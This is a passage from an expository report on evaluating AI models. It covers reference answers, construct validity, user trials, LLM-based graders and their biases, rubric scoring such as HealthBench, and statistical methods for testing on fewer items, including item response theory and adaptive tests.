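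When Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down, so 4/7 and 1/2 are both 0. If the person who formalises the conjecture forgets to specify ordinary fractions, then x = y = z = 2 is a solution for every n above 4, since both sides are 0. The three remaining cases can each be proved in a line. Lean would accept this proof, which is valid but proves a worthless statement instead of the conjecture. If the person remembers the fractions but leaves out the condition that n is at least 2, a model can "disprove" the conjecture with n = 1, because 4/n is then 4 and three such fractions add up to 3 at most.

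The formal statement therefore has much the same role as a reference answer. A person writes it before the test, a colleague should check it, and an error in it makes the score wrong. But stating a problem takes far less work than solving it, and the same statement works for every model. Formal checking also covers less than an expert's reading. The First Proof graders found many missing citations, which Williams said might count as plagiarism in a human author, and a proof checker would have missed them all. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, few tasks have a specification precise enough for a computer to check.

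### Right answers and practical use

Even a perfect answer key shows only how well a model does on questions like those in the test. People usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the model reasons well or would help a patient. Testing specialists use the term "construct" for the ability they want to measure, and "construct validity" for how well the test measures it.

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives the example of benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. The problem writers therefore choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model can get every answer right and still struggle with the awkward numbers in an engineer's calculation. The answer key is already correct, so fixing the test means changing the questions.

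Realistic tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it. GDPval, for example, gives the model the full context in each prompt and allows it one attempt. In a real job, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its performance fell.

A model's score on its own answers can also overstate how well people do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do next. The three models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Users left out important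 details or overlooked correct suggestions. A benchmark of medical questions would not have revealed this failure, because it supplies all the details and scores the model's reply rather than the user's decision.

Trials of this kind measure the effect of access to a model. The researchers assign people or tasks at random and compare the average result, Y, in the two groups:

effect = average Y with the model − average Y without it

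The outcome Y can be the time a job takes, the number of mistakes that reach a customer, or a patient's recovery. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues measured time. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Neither a coding benchmark nor a survey of the programmers would have revealed the slowdown. The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of AI's effect, since models have improved greatly.

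Trials take months and cover one group of users and a few models, which developers may have replaced before the results appear. Records of actual use are faster to collect. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. This is evidence that mathematicians find the models useful, but without a comparison group it can't show how much better or faster their work became.

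Trials don't make reference answers unnecessary either. The medical study scored participants who used a model against ordinary reference answers, which physicians had agreed on beforehand. It also scored the models alone against the same answers. Without those scores, the researchers couldn't have told whether the models lacked the knowledge or the users failed to get it out of them.

### Where the claim holds

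Human-written reference answers remain the most meaningful standard for questions whose answer an expert can establish and a colleague can confirm, such as how much tax is due on a given income or whether an insurance policy covers a claim. This is true even if the question is hard or a model can answer it faster than the expert, as long as the reference answer is right.

The case for human-written reference answers is weakest for work that can be good in many ways, such as summaries, advice and translations between major languages. One expert's version is only one competent attempt, so experts can judge quality better by comparing several attempts or checking each against agreed criteria. Comparing a model's answers with reference answers can show that it has the knowledge needed to be useful, but only a trial or evidence from real use can show that people benefit.

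Benchmark builders can check whether their reference answers are better than models' answers by mixing a sample of the two and having experts grade them without knowing which is which. For the illustrative 500-item test, which costs $500,000 to write, having three experts each spend an hour per item on 50 items would cost $15,000 at $100 an hour. If the experts often prefer the models' answers, the builders should improve the references, or treat them as competing answers instead of the standard, before paying for the other 450.

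## Automated graders, with and without a written standard

Expert grading costs as much for each new model as it did for the first, so many evaluators use another language model as the grader. How far they can trust its grades depends largely on whether it works from the question alone, its own answer to the question, a human-written reference answer or a rubric.

### How an automated grader works

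An automated grader's prompt contains the question, the output to judge, instructions, and a fixed format for the verdict so that a program can read it. In single grading, the model passes or fails one output, or gives it a score. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two outputs.

A typical pairwise prompt, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), instructs the grader to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, briefly explain its choice, and then name a winner or a tie. It also includes an instruction meant to prevent a known bias: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." It includes no reference answer.

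Instructions like these don't reliably remove the biases. Some graders, for example, favour whichever output comes first. Krumdick and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the grader changed its choice. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, also used both orders but averaged the accuracy of the two runs. A grader that always picks the first output scores 50% under averaging but produces only ties under Krumdick and colleagues' rule, so results from the two procedures aren't directly comparable.

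Verdicts also vary from run to run. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) report that about 7% of verdicts changed on regrading in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of a health benchmark. A common remedy is to grade several times and take the majority verdict, as Krumdick and colleagues did with five votes. If each vote is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right 94% of the time, but if each vote is right 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small graders whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters.

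Different models make partly different mistakes, so a panel of models can do better than one model voting repeatedly. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. As controls for each case, *GPBam* also gives its graders the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. This test takes little work, and a grader that gives good marks to the solution for a different case is probably rewarding style.

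### No reference, the grader's own answer, or a human's

Krumdick and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the reference material a grader can use. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to the 160 business and finance questions in BFF-Bench and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not sure. The analysts had the human-written reference and could consult anything except a chatbot. All three agreed on 54% of the answers, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% that had no clear verdict. This left 1,036 answers to grade individually and the same 604 pairs used to test the word-overlap metrics.

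Five of the six models then served as graders. Each graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the graders' verdicts and the analysts' in pairwise grading, for all questions and for those the grader had answered incorrectly.

| Grader | All: none | All: own | All: human | Failed: none | Failed: own | Failed: human |
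|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

On the questions GPT-4o had failed, its kappa was 0.28 with no reference, 0.14 with its own answer and 0.80 with a human-written one. Ignoring ties, these values correspond to picking the correct answer in about 64%, 57% and 90% of pairs. The poor result with its own answers is hard to see in its overall kappa of 0.64, because GPT-4o could answer most of the questions, and on those its kappa was 0.78.

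On questions they had failed, all five graders did worse with their own answer as a reference than with no reference. Each difference is within the margin of error, and in single grading four of the five did slightly better with their own answer, so a self-written reference isn't always worse than none. But it was never nearly as good as a human-written one. On failed questions in single grading, the highest kappa with a grader's own answer was 0.34, and the lowest with a human reference was 0.55.

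GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them, found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent, and corrected those by hand before running their experiment.

A good reference can sometimes make up for a weaker grader. In single grading, the small Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 using its own answers as references. Krumdick and colleagues highlight this result in their abstract. In pairwise grading, however, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56.

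The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, graders averaged a kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked, and the difference was not statistically significant. References from unrelated questions gave 0.50, about the same as no reference (0.46). Plausible but wrong references, which people had made by editing in a mistake, gave 0.21, less than half the kappa with no reference.

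Evaluators can let a model draft the answers and pay experts only to check them. This works for questions that some model can answer. For the hardest questions, the draft is usually wrong and the expert has to solve the problem anyway.

### What better graders change

The graders in that experiment date from 2024, and current models have far more knowledge. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about the research literature on perovskite solar cells. Its kappa was 0.982 with the reference answer and 0.557 without it. Without the reference, it rejected 31% of the correct answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones. Giving it passages retrieved from the literature instead raised kappa only to 0.576, probably because the questions required statistics over many papers, which a few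 passages can't supply. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, reached 0.62 and 0.67 with the reference, higher than Opus 5.5 without it.

The average score barely showed these errors because the two kinds nearly cancelled out. Opus 5.5's grades put accuracy at 23% without the reference and 20% with it, but by the error rates above, almost two in five of the answers it accepted without a reference were wrong. The errors might not cancel out for a model with a different accuracy.

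Automated graders can do without a reference answer on questions they can answer themselves, and they can now answer many more. But benchmark builders look for questions that current models fail, so graders most need reference answers on new, difficult benchmarks.

References also help on open-ended tasks, where no single answer is correct. Shi and colleagues had eleven models choose the better of two responses, using five datasets of human preferences that cover instructions, conversation and summaries. With a basic prompt and no reference, the models picked the response that people preferred 72.3% of the time. With a reference from GPT-4o and detailed instructions on using it, the figure rose to 79.1%.

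Part of that gain came from the instructions. The researchers' own prompt reached 73.7% without a reference, so the reference added about five points. Adding a reference to the basic prompt without explaining how to use it gave only 74.0%. Weak graders gained most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, though 12 of those 17 points came from the better prompt alone. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. In a smaller test on deliberately tricky instructions, human-edited references also improved all the leading models.

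The same prompt tells the grader to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This suits instructions with a short, definite answer, but not requests for advice or analysis.

On some matters of judgement, newer models haven't clearly improved as graders. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three benchmarks of software work, including descriptions of code changes and summaries of code. The best automated graders in the original studies agreed with human ratings less than another human did, and three leading models did not consistently improve on them. The paper recommends keeping human review for items on which people disagree.

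An automated grader that does well on human-written work may do worse on a model's. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini graded solutions to German legal cases. It passed a statistical test for whether it could replace an expert on human-written solutions, but failed on model-written ones. Its marks for reaching the correct result correlated with human marks at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on model-written ones. An evaluator should therefore validate a grader on outputs from the kind of model it will grade.

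### When the reference contradicts what the grader has learned

A reference answer helps only if the grader uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* tested whether thirteen graders did so by replacing the correct reference with a wrong one. For example, in a question about a goalkeeper, the researchers replaced Gianluigi Buffon with an unrelated person. They gave the grader two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the new one. A grader that follows the reference it is given should pass only the second answer.

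When researchers replaced the reference answer with a different one, many graders rejected answers that matched the replacement. With randomly chosen replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. With more plausible replacements, its accuracy fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers used the grader's own wrong answer as the new reference. The graders could follow the instructions but often didn't when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. Worked examples, detailed instructions and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

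The researchers found that models did not steadily improve with size, but GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49 points, while a version that reasons at length before answering lost 14, so training in reasoning may help more than size.

A grader is sometimes right to reject a reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that a few graders identified a wrong reference and graded the answer correctly, but most departures from wrong references were errors. The greater danger arises when a fact has changed. If a budget raises a tax threshold and the evaluator updates the reference answer, a grader whose training data predates the budget may reject the new figure and undo the correction.

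One solution is to ask the grader for both a verdict that strictly follows the key and a note of any suspected error in the key for an expert to check. The evaluator can also swap a few references before the real test to see whether the grader follows the new ones.

### Grading its own work, and grading better models

Automated graders tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarises research showing that models recognise their own text and rate it higher. It also cites later work that links the preference to how familiar the text is to the grader. If familiarity is the cause, a grader could also favour answers from other models with a similar style.

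To test whether graders favor their own answers, Krumdick and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, since a grader may rate its own answers highly because they are good. On average, graders passed more of their own wrong answers than of other models', whatever type of reference they had, and also when they had none. The gap was largest when the grader had no reference or one it had written itself. Human-written references reduced both the gap and the overall error rate.

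Even a grader's modest preference for its own answers can matter in a close comparison. Suppose two models each answer 70% of items correctly, and one of them does the grading. It passes every correct answer, 30% of its own wrong answers and 15% of the other model's. It then scores 79% and the other model 74.5%, although they are equally accurate.

Recent measurements suggest a smaller effect when the grading criteria are clear. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own answers and those of three other models, and three graduate annotators graded the same answers. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own answers 2.0 points higher than the annotators did, and the other models' answers 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. The ranking was unchanged, and with only four models, the larger gap for its own answers may be due to chance.

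The usual precaution is to use a grader from another developer. For *MKA*, a benchmark of professional tasks that involve images, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna because Google had built both the benchmark and one of the models tested. They saw no sign that Luna favoured its own family, since GPT-6 Astra came last of four. That ranking is weak evidence, because a model can come last and still have received too high a score.

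A grader also has difficulty with models more capable than itself. In an extreme case, a grader without a reference accepts only answers that match its own, which are right on 60% of the items. A model that is right on those items and another 30% scores 60%, plus any items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the grader. A model that is right only on the original 60% also scores at least 60%. Real graders can recognise some solutions they couldn't have found, but Krumdick and colleagues' results on failed questions suggest that they often can't. GDPval's automated grader also agreed less with experts when grading OpenAI's stronger models.

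A reference answer makes grading much easier, but the grader can still be biased in one direction. Chae and colleagues had a model grade GPT-4o's written answers to fire-safety questions against the officials' replies. The grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It failed another 10.8% that the raters passed, and passed only 0.9% that the raters failed. As a result, it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% from the raters.

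### Rubrics as partial reference answers

When a question has many good answers, as in medical advice, evaluators often use a rubric instead of a single reference answer. Each criterion in the rubric works as a small piece of a reference answer. For example, a grader can check whether a reply "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" without knowing any medicine.

HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark on which physicians' own replies did poorly, shows how much work this takes. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found that about 30% of the criteria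 in the part they used describe something to avoid. The score for a conversation is:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose a user forgot last night's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what to do. In the rubric below, the criterion on doubling the dose and its −8 points come from HealthBench, and the other criteria are illustrative.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
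|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to skip the missed dose and take the next one as usual | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the user to inform the clinic that monitors the treatment | +5 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Asks whether the user has missed other doses | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 |

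A reply that only recommended a double dose would score −8 ÷ 20, or −0.40. The benchmark averages the conversation scores and then limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a negative conversation score still pulls down the average. Reply B gives dangerous advice but still gets a quarter of the marks, because the points for its sensible remarks outweigh the penalty.

Other benchmarks combine the criteria more strictly. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to 615 questions from business school cases both by the share of criteria met and by whether every criterion was met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 49.6% of the questions. With about 14 criteria per question, randomly scattered omissions would leave only about 19% of answers complete, so the omissions must be concentrated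 in certain answers.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives a reply no credit until it meets ten of them. The threshold is ten because physicians' own replies met that many on average. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under this rule. The same replies can thus get very different scores depending on a rule that has nothing to do with the grader.

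Length also affects scores, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a related test with 525 cases from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length.

### Agreement with experts depends on the criteria

In HealthBench's own validation, the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked about 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them about 77% of the time but score only about 0.44 on macro-F1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues checked this on 3,000 of the physicians' judgements and got 0.707 for the grader and 0.681 between physicians.

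A grader's agreement with physicians is less impressive when physicians often disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts and the physician's identity only 2.4%, so differences in strictness weren't the main reason. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but not when the medicine was uncertain. Missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation, so clearer conversations would reduce disagreement only a little.

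These judgements also covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share, so they provide little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of specific ones. A specific criterion that states a fact may well be easier to apply than a general one, such as whether a reply seeks enough context.

Singh and colleagues' results support this. Their criteria state the expected value, the permitted tolerance or the required property, so the grader doesn't need the files the model worked from. Three experts graded work from 50 tasks and agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed and failed 2.1% of the criteria that they passed. The wrong passes often occurred because a file contained the right value somewhere but gave a different one as its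 final answer. The test used mainly important criteria, so agreement on minor formatting might differ.

Such precise criteria take a long time to produce. An expert spent between three and eight hours on each of the 200 tasks, assembling the files, producing a reference solution and writing the rubric. That adds up to 600 to 1,600 hours, not counting a second expert's review. The automated grader doesn't reduce this work, but it saves a great deal of time on grading. The rubrics contain 14,284 criteria, so at a minute per criterion, one person would need about 240 hours to grade a single model.

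A grader can also agree closely with experts and still be stricter than they are. Zheng and colleagues compared graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts. GPT-5.1 had an average macro-F1 of 0.759, close to the 0.772 between the two groups. But it marked only 37% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51% and 54%, so its scores would be 14 to 17 points lower than theirs.

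Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts raised its score from 0.777 to 0.826, higher than the agreement between physicians. The researchers tested it on answers from models that were absent from its training, but apparently on the same 250 cases, so it may do less well on new cases.

### Rubrics that models draft and experts check

Language models can also write the criteria. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where the emergency number, available medicines and insurance rules differ. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and proposed an adapted version of each criterion. A specialist then accepted the proposal, kept a plain translation of the original, rewrote the criterion or deleted it. Specialists accepted 80.7% of the proposals and rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians, who didn't know where each criterion came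 from, both approved 93.6% of the results. They objected to 5.0% of the model's accepted drafts, 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations.

The model spared people most of the writing, but it started from HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which already specified what a good reply should cover and how many points each element deserved. When reviewers objected, it was mostly to medical errors, unclear wording, overlapping or compound criteria, and point values, and the researchers conclude that structure and weights still need a specialist. High approval rates are better evidence that the listed criteria are sound than that the list is complete, since a reviewer can more easily correct a bad criterion than notice a missing one.

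The rubrics were still not easy to apply after experts had checked them. The two reviewing physicians used them to grade the same replies and agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, a kappa of 0.51.

Patel and colleagues instead started from complete answers, the solutions that business school instructors had already written for the cases. A model turned each solution into a list of equally weighted criteria. This method saves the work of writing a rubric but still requires the expert's answer. The equal weights also make a minor observation count as much as the central recommendation. To check the method, three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics for some of the questions and graded the answers before seeing the automatic rubrics.

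A checklist of desirable points won't catch a false statement about something else, a limit that Patel and colleagues acknowledge in their own grading. Negative criteria, which penalize specific mistakes, help only with mistakes that someone predicted. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI-written search summaries with HealthBench's rubrics. Physicians had predicted specific false or harmful claims for some of the summaries, and 22.2% of those summaries contained one. A careful expert reading the whole reply might also notice harmful claims that no physician had predicted, but the rubrics couldn't count them.

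Reusing criteria across questions takes the least human work. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria for tasks with health data and, with help from experts, reduced them to 29 general ones. A model selects those that apply to each new question, so nobody has to write new ones. But the general criteria lose much of the medical content. A criterion that names the correct dose becomes a general requirement for accuracy, and the grader again has to supply the correct dose itself. Yang and colleagues used the general criteria to train models, and measured the results with the physicians' original rubrics.

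## Testing on fewer questions

Automated graders make each output cheaper to grade, but the evaluator still pays for every item. In the illustrative test, an accepted item costs $1,000, so leaving out 100 items before anyone writes them saves $100,000. The number of items a test needs depends on how precise its score has to be.

### How precise a sample is

Suppose an evaluator picks n items at random and a model answers a share p of them correctly. The standard error measures how far such a score typically falls from the model's true accuracy:

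SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of random samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which is the margin of error used here. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 100 items give a margin of about ±8 points, 1,000 items give about ±2.5, and a margin of ±2 takes about 1,540 items. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The illustrative test's 500 items give ±3.5 points, and reaching ±2 would raise its cost from $500,000 to $1.54 million.

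These margins apply to generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy has no such error once the model has answered every item, and the margin for estimating it from a sample of n out of N items is the generalized margin multiplied by about √(1 − n/N). Half of a 500-item benchmark estimates the full benchmark's score to within ±3.5 points, but accuracy on similar questions only to within ±5. Even a method that reproduced the full score perfectly from a few items would estimate accuracy on similar questions only to within ±3.5 points, the same margin as the full test.

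The formula is unreliable for small samples. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right 12% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates tests with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrapping, a popular alternative that estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the same results. Arawjo's software picks a method suited to the sample size and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

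Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP is therefore about as precise as a test with 1,000 unrelated questions. For MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Writing more questions about the same passage, or translating existing ones, takes little work but adds less precision than adding unrelated questions.

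### Comparing two models on the same items

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better needs fewer items if both models answer the same ones. Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly and model B answers 770. If they answered separate samples, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is ±3.6 points, so A's lead could easily be due to chance.

If they answered the same items, only those on which their results differ matter. Let d be the share of such items and D the difference in scores:

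SE of the difference = √((d − D²)/n)

Suppose only A was right on 80 items and only B was right on 50, so d is 0.13. The margin is then ±2.2 points, and A's lead is probably real. Separate samples would need about 2,600 items each to be as precise. Using the same items for both models gives more precision because models tend to fail the same hard questions. Miller calls this gain "free" because it requires no extra testing.

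Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

where v is the variance of the per-item differences. With v = 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 items, and detecting 1 point takes about 8,700.

Running each question several times helps too, because many models give different answers on different runs. In Miller's 198-question example, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Reruns need no new reference answers, but they cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

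### Sampling by group and by disagreement

A stratified sample draws a set number of items from each group, such as each subject or difficulty level. Suppose a model gets 95% of the easy items right and 57.5% of the hard ones, and 60% of the items are easy, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A random sample of 100 might contain 50 hard items and give too low a score. Drawing exactly 60 easy and 40 hard items cuts the margin of error from ±7.8 points to ±7.0, the same reduction as adding 27 items to the random sample.

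The evaluator can also sample some groups more heavily, for example by sending human graders more of the outputs on which two automated graders disagree. The estimate then needs weights. If πᵢ is the chance that output i had of reaching a human, and sᵢ is the human's score, the estimate for N outputs is:

estimated score = (1/N) × sum of sᵢ/πᵢ over the outputs graded

Suppose the automated graders disagree on 200 of 1,000 outputs. The evaluator sends humans 100 of those and 100 of the other 800. The humans pass 50 of the disputed outputs and 90 of the undisputed ones. The plain average is 70%, which is too low because disputed outputs make up half the sample but only a fifth of the total. Each disputed output in the sample should count for two and each undisputed one for eight, which gives a pass rate of (2 × 50 + 8 × 90)/1,000, or 82%.

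Every output must have some chance of being selected for human review. If humans see only the outputs on which the two graders disagree, no weighting can reveal an error that both graders make. Very uneven weights also make the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted outputs can dominate it.

Simple stratification captures much of the available gain. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested sampling methods on evaluations for which they already had every human grade, revealing only the grades for the outputs each method selected. For simple stratification, they sorted outputs into ten groups by automated score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Also using the scores to correct the estimate, as prediction-powered inference does, reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5%. A more elaborate method that concentrates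 human grading on uncertain outputs beat random selection for 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but simple stratification for only four. Unequal sampling sometimes increased the error, when the automated grader was confident about outputs on which human grades varied.

Human grades are also used to check the automated grader. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing which outputs humans grade for this check. The best one measured agreement between the human and automated grades up to 41% more precisely than random selection did.

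### Predicting the full score from a few items

If many models have already taken a test, their results show which items are most informative. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, describes each item with two numbers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of being right. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. Take an item with b = 0 and two models with abilities of −1 and 1. If a = 2, their chances of answering correctly are 12% and 88%, so the item separates them well. If a = 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, and a single answer reveals little. (Auditors use a version of the same theory to find wrong reference answers, as Land and Bikel did.)

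The best-known early use is *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took public results for 395 models on MMLU's 14,000 questions. They used the results from three quarters of the models to estimate each question's parameters, with a version of the theory that allows for several kinds of ability. They then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar parameters and kept the most typical question from each. These questions are called anchor points, a name taken from an earlier method by Vivek and colleagues that grouped questions by how confident models were in the right answer. Each anchor point is weighted by its cluster's share of the questions.

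A new model answers only the 100 anchors. From those answers the researchers estimate its ability, and from its ability they calculate its chance of answering each remaining question correctly:

predicted score = (correct answers on the items run + sum of the predicted chances for the rest) ÷ number of items

If the model gets 78 anchors right and its average predicted chance of answering each of the other 13,900 questions correctly is 0.74, its predicted score is 74.0%. Almost all of that score comes from predictions, so the researchers average it with the weighted score on the anchors, which doesn't depend on the theory being right about the new model.

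The result was within about 2 points of the full MMLU score on average, even for the newest models in the data. For a model with 80% accuracy, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.2 points on average, and reducing that error to 2 points would take about 250 questions. The method therefore saves about 150 questions compared with random sampling, far fewer than the roughly 13,900 it saves compared with the full test.

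An adaptive test chooses each item in light of the previous answers. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), the program estimates the model's ability after every answer and then picks the item with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would sharpen that estimate:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when it has high discrimination and the model has about an even chance of getting it right. A test that picks the most informative question each time soon gives hard questions to a strong model and easy ones to a weak model.

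Hofmann and colleagues tested this on models at many stages of training, using results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that measures the same ability. With ten items, the adaptive test's predictions were off by 10 places on average, compared with 20 for plain accuracy on random items. With 500 items, the errors were nearly equal, at 8.3 and 9.1 places. The adaptive test also largely avoided MMLU questions with known errors, which tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item adaptive test contained about 0.01 of these questions on average, compared with 0.75 for a random sample of the same size.

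Adaptive tests take longer because each item is chosen only after the model has answered the previous one. They also give different models different items, so the evaluator can't make paired comparisons. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that a fixed subset is available immediately but is likely to include some items that are uninformative for a particular model. Neither an adaptive test nor a fixed subset necessarily remains valid when the items are translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that difficulty was the most stable parameter across eleven languages and discrimination the least.

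### Why predictions fail for better models

Most of these predictions fail when a new model is better than the earlier ones, and evaluators most often want to test a new model because it may be better. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested eleven methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, they chose at random which models to learn from and which to predict. In another, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points.

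| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Better models, 50 items | Better models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression predicts a model's full score from its results on the 50 items, using a relationship fitted to other models. This works very well for models similar to those, and selecting the items carefully adds little. But a relationship fitted to weak models may not hold for strong ones, and the errors for better models stay above 11 points even with 200 items. A random sample avoids this problem because it doesn't use other models' results.

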